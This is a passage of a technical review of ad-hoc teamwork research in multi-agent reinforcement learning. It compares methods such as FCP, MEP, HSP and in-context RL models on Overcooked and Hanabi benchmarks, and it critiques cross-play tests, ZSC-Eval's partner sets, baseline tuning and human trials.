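All these methods include a component built specifically to identify partners. In-context reinforcement learning aims to work without one. A large sequence model chooses each action based on a record of its own recent play, including rewards, without changing its weights. In single-agent tasks, such models can improve from one episode to the next.

Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, tested whether this carries over to new partners. They used OvercookedV2, where each cook sees only a five-by-five area and a wrong delivery costs 20 points. The training partners in each kitchen were 80 learned policies from FCP, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi. The test partners were four kinds of script, and each script kept the same policy for all 100 episodes it played with the model.

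The benchmark, first published in May 2026, concentrates on two models. Algorithm Distillation learns to imitate complete records of another agent's progress from beginner to expert, in the hope that it will reproduce the progress as well as the actions. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to pick an expert's action from a record of earlier play. These are their average returns over six kitchens they had trained in, next to those of an agent that acts at random:

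| Scripted partner | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the recipe, contributes little alone | −3.5 | −3.7 | −1.0 |
| Keeps to its own part of the kitchen | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Does one stage of the work | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Does whatever seems most useful | 27.4 | 27.0 | 25.6 |
| All four | 8.1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The partner affected the score far more than the model did. In four of the kitchens, both models earned exactly 40 points, the value of two dishes, with the most capable scripts. The random agent earned between 35 and 40, so the scripts were evidently doing the cooking. In the fifth kitchen, the models showed some useful skill, averaging 5.5 and 9.1 points against 0.2 for random play. In the sixth, they did worse than random play, averaging −7.9 and −15.9 points against 0.

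Returns hardly changed over the 100 episodes. The models' skills and faults were there from the start, and Jing and colleagues conclude that the models play a fixed, average policy. Extending the record from 250 to 2,000 steps brought no consistent gain, though extending it to 10,000 helped somewhat in a few settings. Larger models scored slightly higher in the familiar kitchens, but their returns didn't rise with experience either. Showing the models their partner's actions had mixed effects, helping in some cases and hurting in others. A third model, trained to maximise returns rather than imitate actions, averaged 8.3. In two new kitchens, the three models averaged between 2.6 and 6.9, below the 8.0 average for random play.

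Some of these partners may have been impossible to help, in which case a flat curve doesn't show a failure to adapt. The scripts that keep to their own area can include cooks that block passages, hoard ingredients or barely move. The main results include no agent trained directly with the scripts, so they don't show how much a well-adapted agent could have scored. But the curves were also flat with the scripts that did one stage of the work, where an observant agent could have taken over the other stages.

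Other evidence suggests that learning from the record of play can work. The model in *CooT* (2025), which was trained specifically for coordination, improved over its first 15 episodes with unseen partners and then held its level. This result is averaged over five Overcooked kitchens with 10 to 15 partners in each. PACE improved only slightly in the same test. The benchmark is harder than this test in at least one respect, because its test partners are scripts and all its training partners were learned policies. Its results are therefore stronger evidence against two general methods under a large distribution shift than against learning from the record of play in general.

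### The cost of adjusting

An agent has to act before it has identified its partner. The agent in *ReCollab* (2025), which uses a language model to classify teammates, spends the first 20 steps on a response designed for a default partner. That is only 5% of a 400-step episode, but a cook who starts on the wrong job may need many more steps to undo it. At one minute each, CooT's 15 episodes would take 15 minutes, which is a lot to ask of a person. Macop's trials of every head can take even longer.

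An agent that probes its partner faster has less evidence to decide on, and its decision is even less reliable when the partner fits none of the types it has learned. TALENTS and TBS always choose the closest type, even if none is close, and neither has a response reserved for partners it doesn't recognise. A person who stands still to read the instructions may look just like a cook who never helps. The agent might then take over every job and get in the way once the person starts work. The TALENTS paper acknowledges that the agent can adapt only to partners who behave somewhat like those in its recorded games.

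People also adjust to the agent. If a person and the agent both decide to give way at the same moment, each is responding to a habit the other has already dropped. Jing and colleagues kept their partners fixed to exclude this effect, and the TALENTS experiment swapped partners at a set time regardless of what the agent did. In both tests only the agent adapted, but a human partner would usually adapt too.

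## How do these agents perform in tests their makers did not design?

Most of the scores so far come from researchers who tested their own method with partners they chose. That choice matters because a cooperative agent's score also depends on its partner. It is useful to check how a method scores when other researchers use it as a baseline, since they have no reason to favour it. However, they may put less effort into it than into their own method, and their test partners have weaknesses too.

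### What can each kind of test hide?

The easiest test to run is cross-play, which pairs agents from training runs of the same method that differ only in their random seed. FCP agents play with other FCP agents and MEP agents with other MEP agents, so each method is tested with different partners. A method can score well because its runs all produce similar agents, even if those agents could not work with anyone else.

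Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, compared this test with cross-play between methods. They trained ten Hanabi agents with each of three self-play methods, called IQL, VDN and SAD. These are the average scores out of 25:

| Method | With agents of the same method | With agents of the other two methods |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 13.55 | 12.39 |
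| VDN | 7.70 | 9.97 |
| SAD | 14.12 | 11.32 |

IQL and SAD perform about equally well in the first test, but IQL is clearly ahead in the second. VDN agents do better with agents trained with other methods than with one another, so separate VDN training runs probably settled on especially incompatible conventions.

Cross-play between methods has its own bias because the result depends on which methods take part. If three of them build on ordinary self-play agents, partners with self-play habits may dominate the test. Practical obstacles also limit which methods can be included. Kang and colleagues had to leave CEC out of their tests between methods because its agents receive observations of the kitchen in a different format.

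Some evaluations, including Macop's, test agents with a pool of the teammates that the compared methods produced for training, so each agent meets some partners it has trained with. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, point out that removing these partners makes the comparison unfair in another way, because the agents no longer face the same pool. Training new teammates for the test may not solve the problem either. In their experiments, MEP populations trained with different seeds, settings and network designs learned similar behaviours, so an agent trained with one population may meet little unfamiliar behaviour in a new one.

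Models cloned from human games do not depend on any of the compared methods, but they learn from a limited number of recordings and don't adapt to their partner as people do.

Researchers can also choose held-out partners by a stated rule, such as one script for each job in the kitchen. Every agent then meets the same partners, and others can repeat the test. However, the skills being tested depend on the rule. With partners that each do a single job, an agent can score well by taking over the remaining jobs, but its score may show little about whether it can give way in a narrow corridor.

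Many of these agents are meant to work with people, but people are expensive to test with, differ in skill, and can make a rigid agent look flexible by working around its habits.

### Do scores fall as partners become less similar?

Yu and colleagues also tested the idea behind most population methods, which is that an agent works well with partners who resemble those it trained with. Suppose an agent trained with partner π_train and now plays with partner π_test. Their measure of similarity is

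S = the probability that π_train(τ) = π_test(τ)

where τ is the history up to a randomly chosen move in games between the agent and π_test. If the test partner makes 1,000 moves and the training partner would have made the same move 700 times, S is 0.7.

Yu and colleagues ran 10,000 games for each of the 900 pairings of their 30 agents. Scores rose almost linearly with the partners' similarity. The correlation was between 0.874 and 0.905, depending on the agent's training method, where 1 is a perfect straight line. Squaring these figures shows that similarity accounts for 76% to 82% of the variation in scores. This is more encouraging than MEP's guarantee, which shrinks to almost nothing unless the new partner acts nearly the same as a known one.

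The 900 pairings include 30 in which an agent plays with a copy of itself, and these probably strengthen the correlation because both similarity and score are high. Low scores may also partly cause low similarity, since a game that goes badly leads to situations unfamiliar to both players, where their choices are more likely to differ. Similarity is measured in the same kind of games that produce the score, so it cannot be used to predict how well two agents will play together before they have done so.

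Hanabi may also exaggerate the link, because almost every move gives the partner information and a different move can easily mislead them. In the game with two landmarks, a partner could take a different route every time without hurting the team's performance.

Yu and colleagues used their finding to improve training. For the last 100 of 500 training epochs, they replaced a fifth of the partner's actions with random ones. When the trained agents played with agents from other methods, the average score rose from 11.32 to 13.19 for SAD, from 9.97 to 12.14 for VDN and from 12.39 to 13.25 for IQL.

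Their comparison also included Other-Play, which lowered SAD's score with agents of the same method from 14.12 to 11.35 and with other agents from 11.32 to 9.25. It lowered the averages for IQL and VDN too. In Hu and colleagues' own experiments, Other-Play had raised cross-play scores, but from a much weaker starting point. Other-Play also makes the game harder to learn by shuffling the colours, so the agents may have needed more than 500 epochs.

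### ZSC-Eval: a common set of partners

ZSC-Eval is a benchmark that supplies ready-made test partners and a way to score agents with them. To create a candidate partner, Wang and colleagues add a random set of preferences to the game's reward R:

R + Σⱼ wⱼφⱼ

φⱼ is 1 if event j has just happened and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the weight of that event. At most three events have a weight. For example, a cook might lose 20 points for every soup it delivers itself. That cancels the usual reward for a soup, so the cook has a reason to leave deliveries to its partner. A second player, who receives only the game's reward, learns alongside it and serves as its best response.

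The formula still includes the game's reward, to discourage sabotage. Wang and colleagues also discard candidates that cannot deliver any soup with their best response. This leaves up to 194 candidates per kitchen, many of them similar.

To choose among them, they describe each candidate by what its best response does. They count events such as potting an onion or serving a soup and write the counts for candidate i as a list θᵢ. The entries of the similarity matrix K are

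Kᵢⱼ = θᵢ · θⱼ

and they look for the set of candidates whose matrix has the largest determinant. Suppose one best response pots nine onions and serves nothing, or (9, 0). If the other's counts are also (9, 0), the determinant is 0. With (6, 2) it is 324, and with (0, 3) it is 729.

This method follows Rahman and colleagues' argument that partners should require different responses, but it compares event counts instead of returns. The counts include movement but not its direction, so two partners who walk around a ring-shaped kitchen in opposite directions could have the same counts. The determinant is also zero for any set with more partners than kinds of event, which limits how many partners the method can choose.

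Finally, Wang and colleagues add earlier checkpoints of the selected partners that earn about half as much as the selected versions. The finished sets contain 20 partners in most kitchens and 30 in two.

The score, called best-response proximity, divides the ego agent's return with a partner by the return of that partner's best response. Take two partners whose best responses earn 200 and 40:

| | Return with the first partner | Return with the second partner | Average return | Average proximity |
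|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 180 | 4 | 92 | 0.50 |
| Agent B | 140 | 32 | 86 | 0.75 |

Agent A has the higher average return even though it barely helps the second partner. Proximity corrects this by weighting both partners equally.

But Wang and colleagues then average only the middle half of the ratios, which makes the result less sensitive to outliers. If an agent fails completely with a fifth of its partners, all these failures fall in the lowest quarter, which the average leaves out. The ROTATE and PopGen studies report the score with the worst partner, which would reveal such failures.

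### How did the ranking change?

Wang and colleagues compared seven methods, including HSP from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, in nine Overcooked kitchens, some of them new. They trained the population methods at three population sizes, which gives 27 rankings, one for each kitchen at each size. The figures below are calculated from their published percentages.

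| Method | Times first | Times first or second | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 13 | 19 | 2.0 |
| MEP | 8 | 18 | 2.4 |
| FCP | 1 | 3 | 3.9 |
| TrajeDi | 2 | 5 | 3.9 |
| COLE | 2 | 4 | 4.6 |
| E3T | 1 | 5 | 4.6 |
| Self-play | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |

HSP had an advantage because it builds its training partners in much the same way that ZSC-Eval builds its test partners, by rewarding agents according to random preferences for events. MEP came second without this advantage, which makes its result more impressive.

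COLE fell furthest from its earlier results. In its designers' experiments with a model of human play, it had beaten MEP and FCP in all five kitchens. To save time, ZSC-Eval's designers replaced COLE's Shapley value with a simpler ranking by reward, and COLE had already scored lower with a simpler rule in the earlier experiments. Rivalry is unlikely to explain the drop, since several of ZSC-Eval's designers also worked on COLE. They also removed the part of E3T that predicts the partner's actions, so the low ranks of both methods apply to reduced versions.

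The methods performed similarly in the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages kitchens, where even self-play did well. They differed more in kitchens with several recipes, the only ones where larger populations clearly helped. All the methods came closer to the best response with weaker partners than with stronger ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training populations lack variety among their experts.

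To check whether the benchmark's results match results with people, they ranked five of the methods by their scores with human players and compared this order with the orders from other tests. The ranks in Counter Circuit were as follows.

| Test partners | HSP | MEP | FCP | COLE | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Model of human play | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
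| Self-play agents | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

COLE ranked first when paired with self-play agents but fourth when paired with people. In Coordination Ring, however, the cloned model of human play produced the same ranking as ZSC-Eval, and both differed from the ranking with people only in the order of HSP and FCP. The evidence that ZSC-Eval predicts human results better than a cloned model therefore comes from one kitchen and five methods, one of which came last in every test.

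### How do the methods score as baselines?

The table shows how five methods performed in studies that proposed something else. Each cell gives the score and then the rank, so 2/7 means second of seven. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study and environment | Test partners | FCP | MEP | TrajeDi | LIPO | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, nine Overcooked kitchens | Agents with random preferences | Average rank 3.9/7 | Average rank 2.4/7 | Average rank 3.9/7 | – | – |
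| Same study, three-player football | Agents with random preferences | 0.78, 3/7 (tied) | 0.78, 3/7 (tied) | 0.81, 1/7 | – | – |
| Kang and colleagues, four Overcooked kitchens | Other seeds of the same method | 160, 2/7 | 118.5, 5/7 | – | – | – |
| Same study, four agents and four goals | Other seeds of the same method | 236, 2/6 | 128, 5/6 | – | – | – |
| Teiletche and colleagues, Overcooked | Scripts | 40.5, 4/5 | 33.8, 5/5 | – | – | 86.3, 2/5 |
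| Same study, foraging | Scripts | 0.80, 3/5 | 0.72, 4/5 | – | – | 0.59, 5/5 |
| Same study, hunting | Scripts | 1.27, 3/5 | 1.30, 2/5 | – | – | 1.02, 5/5 |
| Same study, four landmarks | Scripts | 0.93, 5/5 | 1.45, 3/5 | – | – | 1.56, 2/5 |
| ROTATE study, Cramped Room | Learned agents and scripts | – | – | – | – | 145.2, 2/7 |
| ROTATE study, Asymmetric Advantages | Learned agents and scripts | – | – | – | – | 168.3, 7/7 |
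| Loo and colleagues, five Overcooked kitchens | New agents from the three compared methods | – | – | – | 5.66, 2/3 | 5.11, 3/3 |
| Macop study, eight scenarios | Teammates of the compared methods | 1.26, 4/8 | – | 1.42, 2/8 | 1.36, 3/8 | – |

(The ROTATE study also tested FCP, but the table lists only the results that stand out.)

MEP kept its lead over FCP in the ZSC-Eval kitchens but lost it in both of Kang and colleagues' environments, and it came last in PopGen's version of Overcooked. CoMeDi finished second or last in every row that includes it. TrajeDi came first in football by only 0.01 over HSP, with widely overlapping margins of error, and five of the seven methods scored between 0.75 and 0.81.

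The ROTATE study used BRDiv as a baseline and also used some BRDiv agents as test partners. Among the baselines, BRDiv had the best score with its worst partner in Forced Coordination, but it never had the best average. None of these studies used Macop as a baseline.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, FCP, MEP and CoMeDi scored below CECP when paired with a model of human play, as they had with other seeds and with people. Like most papers that introduce a method, the study compares the older methods more clearly with the new one than with each other.

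### Did the baselines get a fair chance?

Researchers know their own method best and usually spend the most effort on it. Kang and colleagues tuned State Blocking for each kitchen, but they list only one population size for MEP (4 partners) and one for FCP (30 partners). Using 4 partners is a harsh test of MEP, because its designers had used five agents and their saved earlier versions.

Small design choices can matter almost as much as the difference between methods. In Counter Circuit, State Blocking led FCP by 61 points. A version of it that penalised agents only for reaching a blocked state, and not for coming close to one, scored 45 points less. One poor choice of this kind could remove most of a baseline's advantage, and readers could not tell the cause from the low score alone.

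MEP trains more often with harder partners, and a setting called β controls how strongly it favors them. Zhao and colleagues used β = 3 for their small population. With 36 partners, this value would give the nine hardest ones 68% of all games. Wang and colleagues found that β should be smaller in large populations and set it to 0.5, which reduces that share to 35%. This adjustment may be one reason MEP did better in their study than in others.

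A shrunken population also hurts FCP in PopGen's landmark game. FCP's four seeds covered an average of 2.8 of the four landmarks, almost the same as the 2.7 that four random choices would cover on average, 4 × (1 − (3/4)⁴). The original method's 32 seeds would almost certainly have covered all four, so FCP came last in this game more because of its small population than because of its method.

Distribution shift cannot explain CoMeDi's two last places in the same study, because its ego agent also did poorly with the teammates it had trained with. In foraging, it scored 0.48 with those teammates and 0.59 with unseen partners. In the hunting game, it scored 0.88 and 1.02. Following CoMeDi's original design, Teiletche and colleagues trained its ego agent partly to imitate recorded games, whereas the other agents learned by playing with their teammates. CoMeDi's population of teammates may therefore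 have been better than one would infer from its scores.

Scores with training teammates are thus a simple check on a baseline. If an agent does badly even with them, something went wrong in training, and its score with strangers is weak evidence of how well the method generalises.

### Why can't scores from different versions of Overcooked be compared?

"Overcooked" now refers to a family of games. Most versions give 20 points per soup, but PopGen's version also rewards intermediate steps, and Loo and colleagues score by counting dishes. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, orders expire and agents choose high-level actions instead of single moves. ZSC-Eval blocks some pointless actions, such as repeatedly walking into a counter, to speed up learning.

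Even the same kitchen with the same reward per soup can produce very different results. Here are the averages for ordinary self-play agents in two studies:

| Kitchen | With own copy, Gessler and colleagues | With own copy, Kang and colleagues | With other seeds, Gessler and colleagues | With other seeds, Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 500 | 278 | 499 |
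| Coordination Ring | 214 | 287 | 96 | 41 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 200 | 138 | 10 |

In Forced Coordination, both groups' agents scored equally well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with agents trained from other random seeds, one group's agents kept more than two thirds of their score, while the other's lost almost all of it. Differences in network design, training or the game's code could explain the gap. A new method that scores 100 with unfamiliar partners in this kitchen would look poor compared with the first group's result but excellent compared with the second's.

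ZSC-Eval divides an agent's return by the best response's return, which removes differences in how many points a soup is worth. The ratio still depends on which partners take part and how well their best responses were trained.

### What do trials with people add?

ZSC-Eval's human trial is one of the largest in this field. Wang and colleagues recruited 152 people through a university and kept the data of 145, aged 18 to 35. About half had played the commercial game. Each person played one-minute games with seven agents in two kitchens, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each agent.

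In the trial, MEP ranked first and FCP second in Coordination Ring, but FCP ranked second and MEP third in Counter Circuit. Which of the two ranks higher with people therefore depends on the kitchen, as it does with artificial partners. COLE came fourth of the five ranked methods in both kitchens, although the students in its designers' own trial had preferred it to FCP and MEP overall.

Testing with more people gives a more precise result for each trained agent, but it doesn't measure how much a method varies between training runs. In Kang and colleagues' study, 40 participants each played once with every method in every kitchen. Each method's agents came from five training runs, so each run got about eight games per kitchen. In Counter Circuit, the FCP agents averaged 103 points when paired with copies of themselves, with a standard deviation of 43 between runs. If scores with people vary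 as much between runs, the average over five runs has a standard error of about 19 points, however many people play.

People's ratings can show differences between agents that scores do not. In Jha and colleagues' trial, participants found CEC less frustrating than E3T, although they scored lower with CEC. Zhang and colleagues' participants rated CECP best for adaptability, frustration and interference, and their teams also scored highest with it.

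In ZSC-Eval's trial, the participants' rankings of the agents largely matched the scores. This is weak confirmation, because participants saw the current score during play, could earn a bonus for a score of 160, and were told to rank the agents by performance. Kang and colleagues instead asked people how far they agreed that they and the AI had coordinated well as a team, and also counted collisions per delivery. State Blocking did best on both measures. But the second measure partly repeats the score, because an agent that delivers little soup has more collisions per delivery even if it bumps into people no more often than other agents do.
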